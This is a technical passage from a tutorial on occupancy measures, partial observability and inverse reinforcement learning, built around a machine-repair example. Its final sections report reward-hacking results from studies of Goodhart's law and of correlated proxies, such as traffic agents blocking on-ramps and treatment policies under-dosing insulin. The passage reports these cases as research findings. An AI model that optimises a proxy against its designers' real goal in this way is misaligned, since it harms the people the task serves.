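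d(Good,run) · d(Worn,repair) = d(Good,repair) · d(Worn,run).

Müller and Montúfar derive this condition for any "blind controller" with two actions, along with its counterpart for general observations. The objective is still linear in d and the flow constraints are unchanged, but the new constraints contain products of variables. If each state always produces the same observation, there are (S − Z)(A − 1) of these constraints for S states, Z observations and A actions, and each contains products of two variables. If observations are noisy, the products can have more factors. The conditions are reliable only if every state has positive mass, because the products involving a state with no mass are zero whatever the policy does in the other states.

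The feasible set is no longer convex, as two blind policies and the point halfway between them show:

| Point | d(Good,run) | d(Good,repair) | d(Worn,run) | d(Worn,repair) | The two products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always run | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Always repair | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Midpoint | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 and 1/12 |

Without memory, the operator could produce the midpoint only by running a Good machine 40% of the time and a Worn one always, which requires telling them apart. With memory, the operator can toss a coin before the first period and, depending on the result, always run or always repair. Memory therefore adds new points to the set of achievable occupancy measures here, although it adds none to the occupancy polytope of a fully observed MDP.

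The blind, memoryless policies form a curve through the machine's triangle. If the operator repairs with probability p in every period, the total reward is

(1 − p)(2 + 1.4p)/(3 + p).

This falls steadily as p rises, so the best blind, memoryless policy is never to repair. The formula is a ratio of degree-two polynomials, whereas varying the action only in Worn gave a ratio of degree one. Müller and Montúfar prove that the degree is at most the number of states that can produce the observations involved. A ratio of degree one always has a maximum at an endpoint, so a deterministic action is enough when an observation identifies the state. With higher degrees, the best policy may randomise, and there may be several local optima.

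Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, describe a maze in which a memoryless agent must randomise to reach the reward. The agent sees only the walls around its cell, and two cells on the way to the reward look identical but require opposite moves. Any deterministic memoryless policy loops forever, while one that chooses randomly between east and west eventually reaches the reward. However, for each observation, some optimal memoryless policy uses no more actions than there are states that could have produced that observation.

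Finding the best memoryless policy is still NP-hard. But an upper bound is easy to compute, because dropping the product constraints leaves the ordinary occupancy program. For the machine this bound is 0.68, and no blind policy can exceed it, with or without memory. If a memoryless policy comes close to the bound, the analyst can stop looking for a better one. A large gap is harder to interpret, since either the policy is poor or the missing information is valuable.

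### Three ways to search for a memoryless policy

The most direct approach is to give the linear objective and the product constraints to a general non-linear solver. Müller and Montúfar tested this in *Solving infinite-horizon POMDPs with memoryless stochastic policies in state-action space* (2022), using random mazes with up to 199 states. The agent started in a random cell and saw only the eight cells around it. When it reached the goal, it earned a reward and jumped to a random cell.

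They compared three formulations at a discount factor of 0.9999, with 100 mazes of each size for the first two and 20 for the third:

- the occupancy measure as the unknown, with product constraints;
- the state values and the policy as unknowns, linked by the Bellman equation for that policy;
- the policy's parameters alone, improved by a gradient method.

All three methods achieved similar rewards. The gradient method became slow on mazes of moderate size, and the running time of the value formulation grew much faster than that of the occupancy formulation. In a second test on mazes with 49 states, Müller and Montúfar varied the discount factor γ. When γ was 0.9999 or higher, the solver failed to reach even a local optimum in about 15% of problems with the value formulation. The occupancy formulation remained stable, and its running time fell as γ approached 1. A likely reason is that the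 reward becomes a steeper function of the policy as γ rises, but stays equally simple as a function of d.

These results support using occupancy measures as the variables, but the solver searches only for a local optimum. The random start also gave every cell positive mass, which the product constraints require.

A mixed-integer program can search for a global optimum among deterministic policies. For the blind machine, let y be 1 if the operator always repairs and 0 if the operator always runs. The products then become linear inequalities:

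d(Good,repair) ≤ y, d(Worn,repair) ≤ y, d(Good,run) ≤ 1 − y, d(Worn,run) ≤ 1 − y.

If y could be a fraction, y = 0.2 would allow the sighted operator's solution, with a total reward of 0.68. The solver therefore has to try y = 0 and y = 1 separately, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observations. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (van Zuijlen and Antunes, 2025) reports that Cohen and Parmentier's mixed-integer method, which plans over a moving window of time, came within 20% of the best value for any policy, including those with memory, on 60% of a large set of benchmark problems. In the paper's own comparison, on problems with 20 states and five steps, the method required too much computation to run with more than three observations and three actions.

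Their alternative adapts policy iteration to finite horizons. In a fully observed MDP, policy iteration can improve the actions at all steps at once. Under partial observation, a change at one step alters which states are likely at later steps, and therefore what a given observation means there. The method improves one step at a time:

1. Work forwards from the start to find how likely each state is when the agent makes observation z at step t.
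2. Work backwards from the end to find the value of each action in each state at step t.
3. For each z, choose the action with the highest average value over the states that could have produced it.

Sweeping forwards through the steps and then backwards saves computation because each improvement needs only one new set of probabilities or values. The total reward never falls, and the method stops when no change to the policy at a single step can increase it.

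On a random problem with 200 states, 50 observations and 50 actions, the method reached the optimum in 0.7 seconds, while a gradient method took 516 seconds to reach the same optimum. It also matched exhaustive search on all three problems small enough to check that way. Random problems may overstate how well the method works, though, since they lack the long corridors and look-alike cells that make mazes difficult. Its policies are deterministic, but they can vary with time, which partly replaces memory. For example, the blind operator can repair the machine every sixth period just by tracking the time.

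### Whose view is incomplete?

In the inverse task, the agent may not see the state, or the observer may not see what the agent sees. These two problems need different solutions.

Take the sighted operator who runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one, and suppose the observer watches through a camera that misreads the machine's condition 10% of the time. The record will show the following shares of discounted time:

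| Camera reading | run | repair |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Worn | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Errors in the recorded states make the operator appear to repair only 69% of Worn machines and some Good ones. No repair cost would make that behavior optimal for someone who sees the state. A linear correction removes the errors if their rates are known and don't depend on the action. The true share of (Worn, repair) is (0.9 × 0.18 − 0.1 × 0.02)/0.8 = 0.2, and the same formula gives zero for (Good, repair). The observer can then use the ordinary inverse program.

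If the agent has the incomplete view, correcting the data doesn't help, because the agent is solving a different problem. The blind, memoryless operator with c = 0.6 does best by never repairing. An observer who sees every state, and assumes that the operator does too, will wrongly conclude that c is at least 2/3. Nothing in the record reveals the mistake, because never repairing is optimal for a sighted operator with a cost that high. The operator's beliefs about wear are correct, so this is not the problem of mistaken beliefs about the dynamics.

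What the observer can conclude depends on what the operator can see and remember:

| Operator | What never repairing implies |
|---|---|
| Sees the state | c ≥ 2/3 |
| Blind, but counts the periods since the last repair | c ≥ 2/3 |
| Blind and memoryless | c ≥ −2/3 |

If costs cannot be negative, the last row provides no information. The second row holds because a blind operator who counts becomes almost certain after enough runs that the machine is Worn, and then repairs it if c is below 2/3. But this conclusion needs a long record. At c = 0.6 the first repair comes in the sixth period, so a five-period record can't distinguish this operator from one who never repairs.

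Limiting what an operator can see can also make the operator's behaviour more informative. If a sighted operator repairs Worn machines, an observer can infer only that c is at most 2/3. If the observer knows that the operator is blind and counts runs, a repair in every sixth period, after five runs, implies that c is between 0.598 and 0.634. At a lower cost it would be better to repair after four runs, and at a higher cost after six or more.

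The timing of repairs can help show which kind of operator made the record. Because wear is random, a sighted operator repairs at irregular intervals. It makes exactly five runs before a repair in only one of every 32 cycles on average, so two such cycles in a row would be strong evidence that the operator is counting.

### Inverse methods for agents with partial sight

Choi and Kim extended Ng and Russell's inequalities to POMDPs in 2011. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes their method for recorded behaviour, which collects a finite number of beliefs from the demonstrator's trajectories and checks whether the chosen action is optimal at each. The value of a fixed policy at a given belief is still linear in the rewards, so each check is a linear inequality.

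For the operator who counts, two beliefs are enough. After four runs, another run must be at least as good as a repair, so c ≥ 0.598. After five runs, a repair must be at least as good as another run, so c ≤ 0.634. In larger problems, a test that uses a finite list of beliefs leaves out infinitely many others, so it can accept rewards that a complete test would reject. The observer must also know the beliefs, or know the transition and observation probabilities well enough to reconstruct them.

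Choi and Kim relied on existing POMDP solvers, and their examples were small. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) uses occupancy measures and successive linear programs instead. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. The method looks for the most random policy whose discounted feature totals match the expert's. It alternates between finding a policy for the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the mismatch.

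The policy step includes the flow constraints and the non-convex condition

d(s,a) = d(s) Σ_z O(z|s) π(a|z).

The algorithm uses successive linear approximations of the product of d(s) and π(a|z), as in the search for mistaken beliefs, but it also limits how far the policy can move at each step. It then computes the new policy's true occupancy measure from the flow constraints. If the objective has improved, the algorithm accepts the policy and allows a larger step next time. Otherwise it keeps the old policy and tries a smaller step.

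The check is necessary because the approximation can be inaccurate. Starting from the blind operator who never repairs, the linear program predicts that repairing with probability 0.1 gives d(Worn,repair) = 0.033, but the true value is 0.029. The printed flow equation also needs correction before implementation. The 2021 version omits the discount factor, and both that version and its successor use the observation probability for the state the agent enters instead of the one it leaves.

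The successor, by Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales*, reports fuller tests of the policy step. The comparison is with SARSOP, a solver that works with beliefs, and each had a limit of one hour:

| Problem | States | Linear programs | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 39.24 in 0.1 s | 47.83 in 0.2 s |
| Rocks | 550 | 19.68 in 12 s | 19.83 in 0.05 s |
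| Intercept | 1,321 | 19.81 in 13 s | 19.81 in 81 s |
| Evade | 2,081 | 96.79 in 26 s | 95.28 in 3,600 s |
| Evade, larger grid | 36,361 | 94.97 in 3,600 s | no policy |

Belief-based methods were the better choice on the smallest problems, while linear programs were better on the largest. The table shows memoryless policies. Giving the agent ten memory states raised the maze result from 39.24 to 46.32. Adding memory in this way amounts to finding a memoryless policy on a larger POMDP.

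Learning from an expert who sees more than the learner is harder, because the learner may be unable to match the expert's totals. In the machine example, the sighted operator spends 0.8 of discounted time running a Good machine, while no blind, memoryless policy can exceed 2/3. In the maze, replacing a partially sighted expert with a fully sighted one reduced the learned policy's reward by 57% when the policy was memoryless and by 18% when it had ten memory states.

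Djeumou and colleagues reduce this loss by adding a task specification, a rule in temporal logic such as "never enter a trap, with probability at least 0.9". The rule becomes a linear constraint on how often the agent reaches certain states. With this constraint, the learned policies performed almost equally well whichever expert they learned from. In a simulation of a ground robot with 3,350 states, the learners received ten demonstrations that often crossed gravel. Only the learner with a rule against gravel avoided it.

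These experiments show that the rules improve the learned behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the method recovers the expert's reward. In the maze, entering a trap was one of only three features in the reward, so the rule gave the learner direct information about part of what it was supposed to infer. The method also assumes that the transition and observation probabilities are known, which Djeumou and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

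Later work relaxes this assumption. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) estimates rewards from comparisons between trajectories, using beliefs reconstructed from a learned model. It bounds how much errors in the model's transition and observation probabilities can distort the estimated reward by making those beliefs inaccurate.

This distortion can change the conclusion about whether to repair. Suppose the comparisons show that evaluators treat a repair after a "Worn" reading as an expected loss of 0.54. If the two states were equally likely before the reading and the gauge is 90% accurate, the machine is Worn with probability 0.9, so the repair cost is 0.54/0.9 = 0.6. An analyst who assumes 80% accuracy will calculate a cost of 0.54/0.8 = 0.675 and wrongly conclude that even an operator who can see the machine's state should never repair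 it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* considers an observer who knows neither the agent's reward nor its observation probabilities. An operator who never makes repairs could face a repair cost of 0.7 and observe the state perfectly, or face a repair cost of 0.6 and have no observations or memory. To tell these cases apart, the observer could give the operator a reliable gauge and see whether repairs begin.

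## Checking a recovered objective before relying on it

An inverse program returns a reward that fits its data almost by construction, so a good fit is weak evidence that the reward is right. The five checks below go further, and each is worth doing only if the earlier ones succeed. The example is the largest-margin answer for the machine, a repair cost of c = 0. The true cost is 0.6, but this answer easily passes the first two checks.

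### Fit to the record

The first check recomputes every Bellman slack from the full model, and the second solves the forward problem again with a different algorithm. No slack should be negative beyond the solver's tolerance, and the demonstrator's total reward should equal the best total, apart from any declared allowance. For c = 0, the values are 1.6 for Good and 0.8 for Worn, the two unused actions have slacks of 0.8 and 0.4, and the operator's total of 0.8 is the best possible.

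A negative slack usually means that the inverse program left out an inequality, as the offline program did for actions missing from the data. A duality gap without negative slacks more often comes from inconsistent scaling or a solver that stopped early. If the program has no solution, no reward in the chosen family explains the behaviour under the assumed model. It also helps to divide the gap by the difference between the total rewards of the best and worst policies. If that difference is zero, the reward is degenerate.

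The second check uses trajectories that the analyst set aside before fitting, ideally from other dates or other people. The demonstrator's suboptimality gap is its average Bellman slack, and averaging the slacks is better than subtracting the demonstrator's estimated total from the best possible total. In the four-machine record, the operator's estimated total under the true rewards is 0.725, above the best possible total of 0.68, because few machines happened to wear out. The average slack is exactly zero, as it should be for an operator who made no mistakes.

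If the gap is small on the fitted data but large on the held-out data, there are too many free rewards for the number of trajectories, or the held-out demonstrators behave differently. A large gap on both suggests that the demonstrators often make mistakes or that an assumption about their discounting, constraints, beliefs or observations is wrong.

### The range of each parameter

The third check solves two linear programs for each unknown parameter, one to minimise it over the feasible set and one to maximise it, so 20 unknown rewards need 40 programs. If costs cannot be negative, c can be anywhere from 0 to 2/3. The estimate of 0 is at the lower end of this range because of the selection rule.

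More records of the same behaviour will not narrow a wide range, so the analyst needs outside knowledge or observations under other conditions. A very narrow range can also be a sign of error. For example, if the analysis makes no allowance for mistakes, an operator who forgets one repair in twenty appears to have a cost of exactly 2/3.

If every reward is unknown, potential shaping can make the range for each reward as wide as the bounds allow. It is then more useful to compute the range of the difference in total reward between the two policies being considered, which is also linear in r. Suppose the analyst wants to advise the owner of a machine that always wears out after one period of running (q = 1). Repairing it when Worn earns 1/6 − c/3 more than never repairing it. Over the feasible costs, this difference runs from 0.167 down to −0.056, so the analyst cannot tell from the record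 which policy is better.

### Prediction under changed dynamics

In the fourth check, the analyst predicts what the demonstrator will do under different transition probabilities, then observes what the demonstrator does. At q = 1, an analyst who had inferred a cost of 0 would predict repairs, but the operator stops repairing.

One can look for the cause by adding the new observation's inequalities to the program and solving it again. If a solution exists, as it does here for c between 0.5 and 2/3, the model may be sound and the selection rule may have chosen the wrong reward. If no solution exists, some assumption is wrong. For example, the rewards may have changed along with the dynamics.

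In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured such failures on random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions. They optimised each recovered reward in 1,000 unseen environments and recorded the largest loss of true reward. The loss was 0.18 when the reward was recovered from 100 expert trajectories in one environment, and about 0.03 when the same number of trajectories was spread over ten environments that differed from one another to a similar degree. Copying the expert's actions from one environment gave a loss of 0.15, slightly better than optimising the reward recovered from one environment. They attribute the single-environment loss to a bias that more demonstrations from the same environment cannot remove.

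The test environment should therefore differ from the original at least as much as the environment where the analyst will use the reward does. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations from one environment are enough to recover a reward that transfers when the transitions change slightly. Its condition for transfer to arbitrary transitions requires demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments.

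### Sensitivity to the discount factor and transitions

The last check repeats the inverse program with other plausible values of the quantities that the analyst assumed. For estimated transitions, one can resample the trajectories with replacement, re-estimate the probabilities and solve again. For the machine, the upper bound on c changes as follows:

| Assumption changed | Upper bound on c |
|---|---|
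| None (γ = 0.5, q = 0.5) | 0.667 |
| γ = 0.45 | 0.581 |
| γ = 0.55 | 0.759 |
| q = 0.4 | 0.714 |
| q = 0.6 | 0.625 |

An error of 0.05 in the discount factor is enough to exclude the true cost of 0.6. When the recovered cost is this sensitive to the assumed discount factor, the analyst should report it for a range of discount factors or find separate evidence about the agent's patience.

### When a wrong reward is close enough

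A recovered reward does not have to be exactly right. Suppose r̂ differs from the true reward r by at most ε for every state-action pair. Let d̂ be the best occupancy measure under r̂, and d⋆ the best under r. The true reward lost by optimising r̂ is

Σ r d⋆ − Σ r d̂ = Σ (r − r̂) d⋆ + Σ r̂ (d⋆ − d̂) + Σ (r̂ − r) d̂.

The entries of an occupancy measure sum to 1, so the first and last terms are at most ε each. The middle term is at most zero because d̂ is the best occupancy measure for r̂. The loss is therefore at most 2ε of total reward, or 2ε/(1 − γ) of unscaled value. The proof doesn't use the transition probabilities, so the bound holds in any environment where the two rewards stay this close. The bound is also tight, because if two actions are worth 0 and 2ε and the recovered reward gives ε to both, an agent that chooses the worse action loses 2ε.

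Fitting the behaviour does not make ε small, because a fit only requires the slacks to have the right signs. With c = 0 the error is 0.6, and collecting more records at q = 0.5 does not reduce it. The error is harmless at q = 0.5, since run-then-repair is optimal under both the recovered and the true cost. At q = 1, an agent that optimises the recovered reward still repairs Worn machines. This policy has d(Good,run) = 2/3 and d(Worn,repair) = 1/3, so it earns 2/3 − 0.6/3 = 0.467 under the true cost, compared with 0.5 for always running the machine.

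Hand-written rewards have the same problem. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found that in many realistic cases the designer's reward can be arbitrarily far from the true one in some states, so no useful bound ε exists.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

The largest difference ε can also exaggerate an error. The shaped rewards with free repairs differ from the true ones by up to 0.6, yet at q = 0.5 they rank every policy identically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a family of distances that ignore such differences. One version has three steps:

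1. Replace each reward by the smallest one that is equivalent to it after potential shaping, measuring size by the square root of the sum of squares.
2. Divide each result by its size.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two.

If rewards depend on the next state, the first step also removes differences that average out over next states. The distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

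The first step projects a reward onto the directions in which occupancy measures can vary. For the machine, these directions lie in the plane of the triangle. After projection, the rewards with c = 0 and c = 0.6 are 27° apart at q = 0.5, a distance of 0.23, and 37° apart at q = 1, a distance of 0.31. Because the distance depends on the transitions, the analyst should use those of the environment where the reward will be applied.

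Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance gives upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss. If an analyst switches from one policy to another that r̂ ranks at least as high, the loss of true reward is at most a constant times the distance times the range of true totals. For at least one such switch, the loss is at least a smaller constant times the same product. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards, the distance's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier measures.

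Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 instead of 0, although the method still ranked the four test rewards correctly by distance from the original. Measuring a recovered reward's error also requires the true reward, so the distance is mainly useful for tests with simulated demonstrators and for comparing two candidates, such as rewards recovered under different discount factors.

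### Small errors in the model of behaviour

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use this distance to study what happens when an agent does not behave quite as the analyst assumes. Their results are mostly negative. For the standard models of behaviour, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can put the recovered reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one. Small errors in the observed policy can cause equally large errors in the recovered reward if the model makes behaviour a continuous function of reward. However, an error in the assumed amount of randomness in the agent's choices only rescales the reward.

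To see how a tiny error can matter so much, suppose the machine's rewards may depend on the next state, and a Good machine earns 1 + K if it stays Good after a run and 1 − K if it wears out. When the probability of wearing out, q, is 0.5, the average reward is 1 for any K, so K cannot be inferred from behaviour at that q. At q = 0.51, the average is 1 − 0.02K, which is −1 when K = 100. A very large shaping potential has a similar effect when rewards depend only on the state and action.

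Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same reasoning to transfer. Even if the behaviour model is correct, any change in the transitions or the discount factor can put the recovered reward at the maximum distance from the true one. They also prove that, under their criterion, the basic linear program's assumption of exact optimality is not robust to any misspecification.

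These theorems describe the worst reward an algorithm could return, not a typical one. In the example, keeping K between −1 and 1 limits the change to 0.02. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of rewards might avoid some of the negative results, provided the true reward stays in the set. The analyst therefore has reason to bound the rewards and do the fifth check numerically, since a close guess at γ or P guarantees little by itself.

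### When more optimisation starts to hurt

Sometimes the analyst has to use a reward that is probably wrong. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues study what happens as an agent optimises such a reward, called a proxy, more and more strongly in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target.

In their explanation, the agent starts inside the occupancy polytope and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the projected proxy and true reward are less than 90° apart, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches the polytope's boundary, it has to turn and follow the boundary. After this turn or any later one, the new direction may lower the true reward.

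The machine at q = 1 is an example, with c = 0 as the proxy and a start from random choices:

| Point on the path | Proxy total | True total |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 0.375 | 0.300 |
| Path reaches the edge | 0.656 | 0.469 |
| Best policy for the proxy | 0.667 | 0.467 |

At the edge, the operator always runs a Good machine and repairs a Worn one with probability 0.91. Raising that probability to 1 increases the proxy but lowers the true total.

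Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments on grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped problems with randomly drawn rewards. They mixed pairs of rewards to create proxies at various angles to the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs.

Their remedy is to stop early. If the analyst knows that the angle between the projected rewards is at most θ, the agent should stop at the first step for which

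(gain in proxy total) / (distance moved in d) < sin θ × (length of the projected proxy).

Beyond that point, some reward within the angle θ would fall. The printed pseudocode reverses the inequality, so an implementation should use the form given here. For the machine, the right-hand side is 0.327 at the true angle of 37°. The gain per unit of distance is 0.548 inside the triangle and 0.267 along the edge, so the agent stops when it reaches the edge. Its true total there is 0.469, below the 0.5 available from always running. If the assumed angle had been below 29°, the agent would have continued along the edge.

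In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward, but the average reward lost by stopping early was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment's size and type. The rule is therefore best suited to problems where avoiding a decline matters more than performing well.

The 19.3% frequency may have little bearing on real errors. John Wentworth, commenting on a blog post about the paper, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that optimizing a proxy within ε of the true goal everywhere loses at most 2ε. He argues that real failures come from proxies that stop approximating the goal at all outside familiar situations. In one of his examples, a bounty on dead snakes led people to farm snakes. Another commenter calls uniformly random rewards "an extremely dubious assumption". One of the researchers replied that the angle they use to compare rewards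 weights all state-action pairs equally, so two rewards can agree on ordinary behaviour and still be far apart.

The objection applies strongly to recovered rewards, because their errors are systematic. These errors lie in directions that the demonstrator's behaviour does not reveal, such as the cost of a repair that is worthwhile anyway. The geometric explanation still holds, but an analyst has no easy way to find θ.

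### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues start from the situations in which a proxy is known to work. They assume that it has a correlation ρ > 0 with the true reward over the state-action pairs that some base policy visits. Let d_B be the base policy's occupancy measure and d the new policy's, and measure the distance between them by

χ² = Σ d(s,a)²/d_B(s,a) − 1.

If σ and σ̂ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, then

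(true gain)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) [ (proxy gain)/σ̂ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²) ].

The agent therefore maximises the proxy total minus a penalty proportional to √χ². A positive right-hand side guarantees an improvement on the base policy.

A common alternative penalises differences in action probabilities, usually measured by KL divergence. But small changes in action can add up to large changes in state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that saved money by giving slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

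Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Action penalty (KL) | Occupancy penalty (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
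| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the traffic problem, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic on the highway could move freely. In the language-model test, a larger reward model served as the true reward. Each conversation there is in effect a single decision, so only the form of the penalty differs.

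The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in every environment, but the table uses the best penalty strength for each method, and finding that strength required the true reward. The χ² penalty worked over a wider range of strengths, which makes a rough choice of strength safer.

The natural base policy for a recovered reward is the demonstrator's. Run-then-repair visits only two state-action pairs, so the rewards with c = 0 and c = 0.6 have a correlation of exactly 1 over them. But any policy that takes another action uses a pair with d_B = 0, which makes χ² infinite. The guarantee therefore covers only the operator's own policy, and the analyst cannot use it to decide whether to stop repairing at q = 1.
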